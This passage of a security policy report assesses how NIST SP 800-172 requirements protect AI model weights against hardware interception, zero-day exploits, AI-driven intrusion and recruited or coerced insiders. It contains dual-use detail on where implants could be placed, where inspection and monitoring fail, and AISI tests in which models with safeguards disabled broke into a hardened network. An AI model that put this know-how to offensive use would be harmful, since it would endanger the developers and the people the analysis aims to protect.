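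Under requirement 3.5.3e, a contractor must block components from connecting to its systems unless they are known, authenticated, properly configured or otherwise trusted. One way to check is attestation, in which a device proves its identity and configuration, for example with a cryptographic fingerprint. Attestation can expose a substituted device, but an altered device may still produce the right fingerprint if the fingerprint doesn't cover the altered part.

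Only requirement 3.14.7e concerns whether hardware is correct rather than merely unchanged. The contractor must verify chosen software, firmware and hardware by methods that the agency specifies, which could include laboratory tests of chips. However, Ross and colleagues explain only one method, formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program has some property. They concede that it generally takes too long for commercial operating systems and would probably suit only limited uses, such as cryptographic protocols. A proof about a design also can't show whether somebody altered a particular unit in a warehouse.

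Two of the resiliency requirements in SP 800-172 are also somewhat relevant to altered hardware. SP 800-172 recommends diversity (3.13.1e) partly because a supply-chain attack on one product can then disable only part of a system. This helps keep a service running, but it may make secrets easier to steal. If a developer stores its model weights on servers from three manufacturers, a thief can choose which manufacturer to compromise. Switching suppliers unpredictably, one of the suggestions under 3.13.2e, is more useful against interception because the attacker has less time to find out which shipment to intercept.

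### The supply-chain family in Revision 3

The September 2025 draft of Revision 3 withdraws 3.11.6e, 3.11.7e and 3.14.7e and creates a family of five supply-chain requirements. The judgments in the last two columns are inferences from the wording:

| Requirement in the draft | What it could catch | What it could miss when a state alters a genuine part |
|---|---|---|
| Notification agreements (03.17.01E) | A compromise that the supplier discovers and reports | One that the supplier doesn't know about, or that a government forbids it to disclose |
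| Inspection (03.17.02E) | Broken seals, odd packaging, visible extra parts | Changes inside a chip, skilled repacking, and any machine that nobody inspects |
| Component authenticity (03.17.03E) | Counterfeit and relabelled parts | A genuine part with something added |
| Provenance (03.17.04E) | A gap in a component's history, or an unexpected owner | A diversion that nobody recorded, or false records from a front company |
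| Pedigree (03.17.05E) | Parts or firmware that differ from the maker's records | A change made before the maker created the records, or one that the measurements don't cover |

The inspection requirement is an improvement, because the 2021 edition had no requirement to look for tampering in equipment. The agency can call for inspections at random, at set intervals or when something seems wrong, such as a change in packaging, factory or seller. But Ross and Pillitteri say the requirement applies to equipment removed from areas the organization controls, and give the example of staff returning from high-risk places. A new server has never been in an area the organization controls, so an agency worried about interception should explicitly include new deliveries in the requirement.

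Pedigree is probably the most useful of the five against interception. A manufacturer can record a server's components, serial numbers and firmware fingerprints at the factory and bind the record to the hardware. The buyer can then compare the record with the server that arrives. A NIST practice guide demonstrates such checks on laptops and servers with commercial and open-source tools. The checks could reveal a replaced drive or changed firmware. They would be less likely to reveal a device that only listens to a wire, because it need not be visible to the inventory software. They also depend on an honest manufacturer, and if press accounts of the pager operation are right, the company that would have supplied the records worked for the attacker.

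Requirements in other families offer partial protection. Under 03.10.02E, a contractor must control which components enter and leave its facility and keep records of them. This helps against swaps at the loading dock, but not against tampering before the components arrive. Under 03.14.10E, a contractor must protect the firmware that starts a machine, and Ross and Pillitteri warn that unauthorized changes to it may indicate a "sophisticated, targeted attack". Their suggested protections include checking updates before installing them, but if an attacker altered the firmware before delivery, the altered firmware might be performing that check.

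The withdrawal of 3.14.7e is a step backwards. Ross and Pillitteri say that other requirements now address it, and list one from the baseline and four enhanced requirements, which cover integrity checks, boot firmware protection, memory protection and component authenticity. The four enhanced requirements are sensible, but none requires a contractor to establish that a chip does only what it should. The practical loss is small, because the Pentagon never enforced 3.14.7e through CMMC and NIST hadn't explained how to carry it out for hardware. But an agency that wanted to require such testing has lost the obvious place to do so.

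### The missing tamper-protection control

NIST took the five requirements from SP 800-53, a catalogue that also contains a control aimed more directly at interception. The draft leaves out this control, SR-9, which requires an organization to run a tamper protection program for its systems or components. An online copy of the control, *SR-9 Tamper Resistance and Detection*, calls strong identification combined with tamper resistance or detection "essential" to protecting components during distribution and use. *SR-9*, a guide from the security vendor UpGuard, mentions attackers who intercept shipments or modify firmware before a device reaches the data center.

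Federal agencies use SR-9 mainly for high-impact systems, whose compromise could do severe or catastrophic harm. But *SR*, which lists the supply-chain controls for low-impact systems, already includes the controls on which three of the draft's five requirements are based: notification, inspection and component authenticity. NIST is thus offering contractors these three measures as enhanced protection against the APT, although agencies already apply them to their least sensitive systems.

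The draft also leaves out two narrower measures from the catalogue. Under the first, organizations check that a component is genuine and unaltered. *SR-4 Provenance* mentions signs that staff can spot before accepting a delivery, such as broken seals and incorrect labels, and suggests that the manufacturer might examine a suspect item forensically. Under the second, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-10(3) Hardware Integrity Verification*, a product's developer gives buyers a way to verify its hardware, such as hard-to-copy labels and serial numbers they can check.

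When NIST announced the final Revision 3 in May 2026, it said it had expanded the supply-chain requirements, but the announcement doesn't list them or mention tamper protection. An agency that wants SR-9 should check the final text and add it to the contract if it's missing. Because CMMC Level 3 still uses the 2021 edition, defense contractors at that level don't yet have to meet even the five requirements in the new family.

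SR-9 would not stop every interception. A leading intelligence service can probably copy many kinds of seal, given time. But a shipment that arrives three weeks late attracts attention, so the attacker has to open, alter and repack it quickly. This is harder if the seals have random patterns that the factory has photographed, or if sensors erase a cryptographic key when somebody opens the case.

### From the chip plant to the rack

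An AI developer depends on an unusually long chain of custody. The exact route varies, but a GPU server typically passes through these hands:

| Stage | Who has custody | What a state could do | What the developer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plant | Contract chipmaker | Add or change circuits | Very little without the design files and a specialized laboratory |
| Chip packaging | Packaging company, which combines processors with memory | Add or replace a chip inside the package | X-ray images, compared with a trusted sample |
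| Board assembly | Electronics factory and its subcontractors | Add a component or substitute an altered one | Photographs and X-rays, compared with the design |
| Server assembly | Server manufacturer | Install altered firmware or parts | Signatures and factory records |
| Storage and freight | Warehouses, carriers, customs officials | Open, alter and repack the server | Seals, travel times, factory records |
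| Installation | Data center operator and its contractors | Swap parts or attach a device | Delivery logs, cameras, escorts |
| Repair | Repair company or manufacturer | Return an altered part | The same checks as for a new delivery |

The developer controls at most installation and part of repair. If it rents computing power from a cloud company, it may control neither. It then depends on promises from the cloud company, which depends on promises from manufacturers.

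A state has the easiest legal access to hardware during shipping, because its customs officers can open shipments that cross its territory. Altering chips at the plant is much harder, and if the plant sells the same chip to hundreds of customers, the attacker has to alter many of them or find out which ones are going to the target. A developer that orders chips of its own design can choose what goes into them, but the attacker then no longer has to work out which chips to alter, because every chip in the batch is meant for that developer.

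The attacker may not need to tamper with the GPUs. Each server usually has a management controller, which lets staff restart and repair the machine remotely, and a network card, which handles the data going in and out. Both are attractive places for an implant. Network switches are too, because a cluster has far fewer of them than GPUs and each one carries data for many servers.

Even a well-placed implant doesn't give the thief a copy of a frontier model, because the weights are very large and the implant has no obvious way to send them out of an isolated network. It might instead steal an encryption key, open a route for a later break-in or corrupt calculations during training. A hidden device with its own radio could bypass the company's network, as the reported trackers presumably did. But a tracker sends a few numbers to report its position, and sending a terabyte would take far more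 power and time. The limits on outgoing data that RAND recommends are therefore still worth having when the hardware is suspect, provided that the equipment enforcing them has not been altered too.

### What inspection can find

The simplest inspection is a check of seals and labels on the loading dock. A technician who opens the case can find an extra circuit board, and might have found the trackers. X-rays and automated photography can reveal a small added component if there is a trusted board to compare with the one being inspected. To find a change in a chip's circuits, specialists typically grind away its layers, photograph each one under an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. This destroys the chip, so a clean result for a sample doesn't prove that the chips in the racks are clean.

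That matters a great deal when an attacker has altered only a few machines. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers of eight, and inspects a random 5% of the servers, or 625. The chance of finding at least one altered server depends on how many there are and on how often an inspector recognizes the alteration:

| Altered servers | 5% inspected, inspectors always recognize it | 5% inspected, inspectors recognize it half the time | All inspected, inspectors recognize it half the time |
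|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

Random inspection therefore works well against a factory that alters hundreds of servers, but poorly against a service that alters only one. The last two columns are also optimistic because they treat each inspection as an independent chance to find an implant. An inspector who misses an implant that looks exactly like an ordinary component will probably miss it every time.

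If opening and photographing a server took two hours, inspecting all 12,500 would take 25,000 hours, or about a dozen people working for a year. Their wages would be a small expense for a cluster worth billions of dollars, though the delay might be a bigger problem. False alarms would add to the work. If automated comparison wrongly flagged 1% of servers, staff would have to investigate about 125 unaltered machines, and might find one altered machine or none. Manufacturers also change parts during production for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of one brand of capacitor, so two unaltered servers of the same model may not match.

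The comparison works only if the trusted sample is clean. If somebody altered the whole production run, every server would match the sample. The developer would need the original design files to notice, and a manufacturer may be reluctant to share them. Even with the files, the developer may miss changes inside the chips. The Defense Science Board estimated that a full test of one complex chip would take years.

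A developer that can't check all its hardware thoroughly can focus on the machines that store encryption keys, manage the cluster and control outgoing data, which might number in the dozens or low hundreds. It could send its own staff to collect these machines from the factory, X-ray every one and keep them under guard until installation. An agency could require most of this under SP 800-172.

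## Stockpiles of unknown software flaws

Even a server that arrives as its maker built it runs software with many bugs. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, falling to a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. At those rates, a reviewed operating system of 50 million lines would have between 1,500 and 100,000 bugs. Most are harmless, but some let an attacker take control of the machine. An intelligence service that finds one of these before the software's maker does has a zero-day. It can write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw, and save it for a target important enough to use it on. The exploit will work even against a company that installs every update on the day it comes out.

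### How states acquire, keep and lose zero-days

States employ researchers to look for flaws and buy exploits from specialist companies. Chinese law also requires flaws to be reported to the state. In the data Ablon and Bogart studied for RAND, the median time from finding an exploitable flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days, though one exploit took 955. They concluded that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

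Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, relied on four zero-days in Microsoft's software. Researchers who analyzed it in 2010 found that one flaw let it run when somebody viewed the contents of an infected USB drive, so it could reach machines with no internet connection. Another let it spread between machines that shared a printer, and the remaining two gave it full control of the machines it reached. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, used up all four flaws in one operation, because Microsoft fixed them once it learned of them.

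A state can also lose its exploits to other attackers. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of NSA exploits, including EternalBlue, which attacked file sharing in Windows. According to press accounts, the NSA had used it for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a fix a month before the leak, but many organizations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to computers in about 150 countries. In June the NotPetya malware, which also used EternalBlue, caused billions of dollars of damage. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

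The US government decides case by case whether to tell a software maker about a flaw it knows about. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, a board of agencies weighs the flaw's value for intelligence against the harm if someone else finds it. The board's members include the NSA, the CIA and the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency. The charter generally favors disclosure, with exceptions such as flaws that an agency obtained under a nondisclosure agreement, and the board reviews the flaws it has withheld every year. An American AI developer cannot know whether its own government is withholding a flaw in the software that protects its weights.

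China's government has a more direct source of flaws, because since September 2021 makers of network products have had to report them to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Researchers generally may not publish details before a fix exists, or share them with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. A fix can take weeks, so if China's intelligence services see the reports, as many Western analysts believe, they steadily receive flaws they can still exploit. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to heavier use of zero-days by China-based groups.

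### How long a stockpile lasts

Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, using rarely available data from a source they call BUSBY. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No feature of a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile.

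If a state holds 20 secret flaws and loses them at that rate, each has a 94.3% chance of staying secret for a year. About 19 (20 × 0.943) would still be secret after one year, and about 17 (20 × 0.943³) after three.

Other figures give a less comfortable picture for the state. An average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13.5% of flaws die each year, if they die at a constant rate. Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a company that sells exploits, put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. The last three rows below assume a constant rate of loss:

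| Assumption | Flaws left after one year, out of 20 | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Others disclose 5.7% a year | 18.9 | 16.8 |
| Average life of 6.9 years | 17.3 | 12.9 |
| Average life of 1.4 years, as for bought exploits | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Average life of one year, the seller's estimate | 7.4 | 1.0 |

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy mainly want to know how often a rival service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. For an AI developer, though, public disclosure is the more useful measure, because the software's maker has to learn of a flaw before it can fix it. A bigger problem is that all the data came from one source and may not be typical.

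These averages are for single flaws, and a chain of exploits is more fragile. An attacker who needs five particular flaws, one for each layer of a developer's defenses, has only a 41% chance that all five are still secret after three years, even at the 5.7% rate. With one spare for each layer, the chance of still having a complete chain rises to 88%, so the size of a stockpile matters a great deal in a long operation. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but a leak like the one in 2017 can expose much of a stockpile at once.

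### A flaw for every layer

The baseline, SP 800-171, deals with software flaws mainly by requiring contractors to look for known ones and correct them promptly. This does nothing about a flaw that nobody has reported. Prompt patching does force an attacker to use a zero-day where an old exploit would otherwise have worked. That will deter many criminals, but a state with 20 zero-days in reserve would use up only one of them.

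The enhanced requirements are more useful here because they assume that some attacks will succeed. Isolation, monitoring and rebuilding should hinder an intruder who has already used one zero-day. How much they hinder an intruder who has several zero-days depends on how the contractor implements these measures.

Requirement 3.13.4e lets a contractor use physical isolation, logical isolation or both. Logical isolation depends on software such as a firewall or a hypervisor, which divides one computer into several virtual ones. A flaw in the hypervisor can let an attacker move from a virtual machine that runs harmless test code to one that holds model weights. State-linked groups have also repeatedly exploited flaws in firewalls and remote-access gateways in recent years. A contractor can therefore comply fully with the requirement and still lose the isolation to a single zero-day. Physically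 separate machines are safer, although Stuxnet showed that malware can still reach them on a USB drive.

Monitoring can still catch an intruder who used an unknown flaw, but the monitoring program often runs on the machine it watches. An attacker who takes full control of that machine may be able to switch the program off or feed it false data. Sensors on separate equipment are harder to disable or deceive, especially if data can flow to them in only one direction.

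Ablon and Bogart distinguish an exploit, which gets the attacker in, from an implant, which keeps the access open. Periodically rebuilding a server, under requirement 3.14.4e, deletes most implants, though usually not those in firmware. It also restores the original software, including the flaw, so the attacker can use the same exploit again. But the attacker has to repeat the break-in after every rebuild, and each attempt gives the defender another chance to notice, so rebuilding is much more useful with good monitoring than without it.

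Adding layers of defense helps a great deal against an attacker that knows of few flaws, but much less against one that knows of many. If an attacker has a 50% chance of holding a working exploit for each layer, it can get through two independent layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. If the chance is 90%, the figures are 81%, 66% and 43%. These numbers are illustrative, and real layers are rarely independent. A firewall, a hypervisor and a monitoring server may all run Linux, in which case one flaw could open all three.

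Defenses work best against unknown flaws when they contain very little software to attack, as with physical separation and the hardware limits on outgoing data that RAND recommends at SL4. SP 800-172 lets a contractor rely on software instead, so an agency that wants these barriers must require them in the contract.

### AI and the supply of flaws

AI models now find flaws much faster than the people in RAND's data did. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had found 22, 14 of them high-severity. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

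This should shorten the life of a stockpile. If AI raised the yearly loss from 5.7% to 50%, a state with 20 flaws would have 10 after one year and two or three after three years. The true figure is unknown, because nobody has published a study like RAND's for the period since these models appeared. It depends partly on why independent researchers seldom find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart suggested that flaws might be plentiful, or that each one might be hard to find, but they could not settle which. If flaws are plentiful, defenders could fix 271 in a browser and attackers would still have many others. If they are scarce, a few years of AI-assisted repair could remove most of them, at least in software that people still maintain. Ablon and Bogart call flaws in abandoned products "immortal", since no update will remove them.

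Attackers can use the same tools to replace the exploits they lose. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports tests of how well OpenAI's model finds zero-days in real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. A state may soon have less reason to save exploits for years if it can find new ones in the week before an operation. A thief who steals a frontier model's weights and removes its safeguards can also use the model to find flaws for the next theft.

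Speed of repair then matters more than the number of flaws anyone has stockpiled. When a maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who hasn't updated. An AI developer may be reluctant to update if that means restarting thousands of servers in the middle of a training run. Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). That seems right for now, though a developer with its own frontier model is better placed than most defenders to close the gap.

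So far, attackers have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. In late November, the NCSC described a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is good evidence about ordinary criminals but much weaker evidence about intelligence services, whose zero-days the NCSC would be less likely to notice.

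### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks on their own. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, which simulates that of a company doing sensitive commercial research and has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

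The models started on a machine with network access but no password for the company's Windows systems. They had to recover the stored form of the main administrator's password for the research department, and AISI gave them no further guidance. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of successes, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median times and costs:

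| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

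Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to respond to an intrusion. It also lacked some Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, and its software was missing updates from September 2026 onward. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But Zorz notes that a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

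The network therefore had many of the preventive measures a careful contractor would have, but not the security operations center and incident response team that SP 800-172 adds. The test is strong evidence that good configuration alone won't stop these models, but it doesn't show whether a competent security team would have caught them. Such a team would have to be quick, since GPT-6.2 Astra usually finished in less than 16 hours and CMMC Level 3 allows an incident response team 24 hours to deploy.

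### Weaknesses in cryptography

Both NIST tiers assume that the mathematics behind approved cryptography is sound. The baseline requires contractors who encrypt CUI to use government-validated products. Validation checks that a product implements an approved algorithm correctly, so it offers no protection if the algorithm itself is weak. The enhanced requirements rely on digital signatures to show that nobody has altered critical software.

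In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither result affected systems in use.

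A mathematical weakness is worse than an ordinary zero-day in some ways. Buying from several suppliers doesn't help if they all use the same algorithm, and layers of defense that seemed independent may fail together. The repair is also slow. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Replacement can't protect encrypted data that a spy has already copied and may later be able to read. Since the companies haven't identified the algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether the main danger is to stored files, data in transit or signatures. A developer should probably keep even encrypted copies of its weights where thieves can't reach them.

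### What a $168 attack does to the attacker scales

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run fits well within the several days and $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest attacker, OC1. RAND's experts had given such attackers at most a 40% chance of finding and exploiting even individual zero-days. The Defense Science Board placed the discovery of new flaws in Tiers III and IV.

An amateur can't simply buy this attack, because OpenAI's public models have safeguards. But at launch OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, a level it defines partly as developing working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help. Somebody who evades the safeguards, steals the weights or waits for an equivalent open-weight model could have much of the same ability. AISI's 2025 tests found that open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months. Its later tests found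 smaller gaps, but AISI cautioned that those tests did not show whether open-weight models would match the most recent advances.

The scales' estimates for zero-days are therefore going out of date, and a developer that mainly fears criminals should plan for attackers with the stock of flaws RAND assigned to OC4, which would mean four independent layers of defense instead of two. The rest of the scales should be kept, because a criminal who can use a model to find flaws for a few hundred dollars still lacks a customs service that can open shipments and the years needed to place a trained agent in a job.

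## Recruited, planted and coerced insiders

A state that controls someone with permission to use the weights doesn't need a software flaw. It can recruit an employee with money or by appealing to their beliefs. It can train an agent and get them hired, or place a remote worker who uses somebody else's name. It can also coerce an employee through relatives, debts or a legal duty to a foreign government. Three of the 35 enhanced requirements in the 2021 version of SP 800-172 bear directly on insiders: dual authorization (3.1.1e), enhanced screening (3.9.1e), and protecting systems when adverse information about a person appears (3.9.2e). The last two do little against coercion, and the effectiveness of dual authorization depends heavily on how a company sets it up.

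### Recruits and volunteers

Twitter is the clearest case of recruitment at an American technology company. In 2014 and 2015, a Saudi official cultivated two employees who could look up private information about the kingdom's critics. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and at least $200,000. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running, opened the data of more than 6,000 accounts in about six months, although prosecutors said his job gave him no reason to. Twitter confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, and he left for Saudi Arabia the next day. In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. The known payments are well within the $1 million that RAND allows for an OC3 operation.

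The best-documented case at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who secretly worked for two companies in China. From May 2022 into 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. Prosecutors said he avoided detection by pasting text from company files into a notes program on his work laptop and saving the notes as PDFs. They charged him in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft, and later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026.

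Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, but the government need not have asked for it. The public evidence showed that Ding founded a company and applied to a Chinese government talent program. It did not show him taking orders from an intelligence officer, so he is better described as a volunteer than a recruit. Investigators may have no handler to follow or payment to trace when the thief is a volunteer, which makes volunteers harder to catch in that respect.

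### Planted agents and false identities

Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago from China as a student in 2013 and worked for an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. He supplied background reports on engineers in the United States whom the ministry might recruit. In 2016 he joined the US Army Reserve through a program for foreigners with useful skills, and falsely denied past contact with a foreign government. He told an undercover agent that once he had citizenship and a security clearance, he would look for cybersecurity work at the CIA, the FBI or NASA. In January 2023 a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

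The FBI stopped Ji before he reached any of those jobs, and there is no public case of a trained agent inside an AI developer. Placing an agent this way takes years, which fits the view of RAND's experts that leading states could do it and criminals mostly could not.

North Korea uses a much cheaper method, in which its IT workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed American identities, mainly to earn money for the government. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running so the worker can control it from abroad. One accomplice, an Arizona woman sentenced in 2025, helped workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies.

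KnowBe4, a security-training company, hired one of these workers in 2024 as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant passed four video interviews, and the background check came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. KnowBe4 noticed the deception only when the new laptop started loading malware, and its security team isolated the machine within half an hour. In 2025 prosecutors said a worker in a similar scheme had opened export-controlled files at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

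These workers usually want a salary, but a government that has one inside a company can give that worker new instructions. Anthropic's applicants with false identities may have been part of something similar, though the company named no state. This route is the easiest of the four to block. A company can meet new staff in person to check their documents and hand over their laptops, and it can require anyone who works with the weights to do so in the office.

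### Coercion

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far it applies to people who live abroad, but even where it doesn't apply, the government can coerce someone by threatening parents who are within its reach.

Chinese officials have used relatives in this way against people in the United States. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official living in New Jersey return to China. In 2017 the campaign's organizers had flown his elderly father in from China to warn him what would happen to the family if he refused. Uyghurs abroad have told Amnesty International that Chinese officials tried to make them inform on others by threatening their relatives.

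None of these people was forced to steal technology. The cases show that the method exists, but not how often states use it against engineers. A coerced engineer, their relatives and the officials involved would all have reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of public cases at AI developers isn't very reassuring.

### Screening and adverse information

Requirement 3.9.1e lets the agency decide what enhanced screening consists of and how often the contractor reassesses people's access. SP 800-172 says that vetting should evaluate qualities such as judgment, loyalty and stability, and should match the risk a person could pose. Its only example of enhanced screening is "additional background checks". An agency could require a second criminal records search or something close to a security clearance investigation.

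The 2021 text of SP 800-172 allows agencies to extend the government's own vetting to contractors' staff. A developer that adopts the standard voluntarily doesn't get that help. The difference is large, because a private company can search court and credit records but not an intelligence service's files.

Screening works best against people who already have something to hide, such as large debts or a false degree. Periodic reassessment might have exposed Ding, who appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company while he still worked for Google. It probably would not have exposed Abouammo, whose money went through an account in Lebanon.

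Once a company learns something that calls a person's access into question, requirement 3.9.2e obliges it to protect its systems while it resolves the matter, for example by limiting the person's access or auditing what they have done. Twitter did roughly this when it confronted Alzabarah, but he had already been viewing users' accounts for months. An insider at an AI developer could steal model weights in a single afternoon, before the company learned anything that would trigger the requirement.

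Coercion can defeat both requirements. Suppose an engineer joins an AI developer in 2023 and passes every check because there is nothing to find. In 2026, officials abroad pressure the engineer by visiting the engineer's parents. The engineer has no new income, debts or friends, and the annual reassessment shows no change in the engineer's job or need for access. No adverse information surfaces, so 3.9.2e never applies. Coercion through debt is easier to discover because a credit check may reveal the debt, but only if the engineer already owed the money at the time of the last check.

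The requirement may even discourage the engineer from asking for help. An engineer who reports that a foreign government is threatening their parents gives the company a reason to question their access. If the company then cuts off that access, the engineer may be unable to work, and colleagues will learn not to report threats. A company could promise in advance that people who report pressure will keep their pay and seniority while they work on something less sensitive. SP 800-172 doesn't require such a promise, but it doesn't prohibit one either.

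### What Revision 3 removes and adds

The September 2025 draft withdraws both personnel requirements. Ross and Pillitteri explain that all the withdrawn requirements are either no longer relevant or covered by others. For these two, they point to Revision 3 of the baseline, which requires contractors to screen people before giving them access, rescreen them under specified conditions, and disable accounts when they discover significant risks associated with the users.

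That replaces most of 3.9.2e well, but it is a weaker replacement for 3.9.1e, because the baseline applies to everyone who handles CUI and the draft doesn't require deeper screening of the people closest to a critical program. An agency can still ask for that screening in a contract, but only on its own initiative.

The Pentagon still enforces the older baseline, which requires screening before access but doesn't mention rescreening. A contract that combined that baseline with the new enhanced requirements would provide less personnel security than the 2021 pair did.

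The final edition of May 2026 probably keeps the withdrawals. Wiley Rein's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* counts 12 withdrawn requirements, the same number as in the draft. NIST did not mention personnel security when it listed the main changes.

The draft replaces the old requirements with two new ones. One, 03.09.03E, requires people to sign access agreements, such as nondisclosure and conflict-of-interest agreements, before they can use systems that hold CUI, and to sign again when the agreements change or at set intervals. Such agreements help prosecutors show that an employee knew the rules, but they are unlikely to stop a spy. When Google questioned Ding in December 2023 about later uploads, he signed a statement saying he had deleted the company's information, but did not mention the files he had taken earlier.

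Under 03.09.04E, a contractor must verify that people who use these systems meet whatever citizenship requirements the agency sets. SP 800-172 notes that organizations may decide to require US citizenship, but gives no specific reason for adding the requirement.

Two additions outside the personnel family may do more against insiders. One has contractors monitor accounts for unusual activity, such as use at odd hours or from unexpected places. It might have caught Alzabarah, but checking location may miss a North Korean worker whose laptop is at an American address. The other, identity proofing, has contractors verify evidence of who a user is, which addresses stolen identities more directly.

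### Citizenship rules at AI developers

Federal agencies do not apply citizenship rules to their own systems by default, because the control NIST took the requirement from is in none of the standard sets for federal systems, according to csf.tools' *PS-3*. The Pentagon uses the control for cloud services but does not limit access to citizens. myctrl.tools' *PS-3(4) Personnel Screening* lists the permitted users as US citizens, US nationals and "U.S. persons", a term that usually includes permanent residents. Other foreigners can be users with official approval, but not administrators.

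The main security argument for such rules is that a hostile government can more easily pressure foreign citizens. They are more likely to have close relatives within its reach, to travel to its territory, to need it to renew a passport, and to owe it a legal duty like the one in Article 7. Citizenship is also much easier to check than loyalty, which is almost impossible to verify. And since screening can't detect coercion, it makes some sense to limit how many people who could be coerced have access to the weights.

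Known cases give this argument only partial support:

| Person | Citizenship | Would a citizens-only rule have kept them out? |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | American | No |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | Saudi | Yes |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Chinese | Yes |
| Ji Chaoqun, US Army Reserve | Chinese, seeking US citizenship | Only until he became a citizen |
| North Korean remote workers | American on paper | Only if the employer discovered the fraud |

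Five rows are too few to establish a rate, but they illustrate how a state would adapt to a citizenship rule. It could recruit citizens, wait for its agents to naturalize or steal an American's name. Naturalized citizens may also have parents abroad, so the rule admits some people who are very exposed to coercion while excluding many whom nobody could coerce.

A developer that applied a citizens-only rule to all its research staff would lose many of its best people, some of them to Chinese competitors, which might help China more than a successful theft. The think tank MacroPolo found that among leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022, 38% had taken their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those with Chinese degrees have since become Americans, so the 38% figure overstates how many people the rule would exclude, but it would still exclude many.

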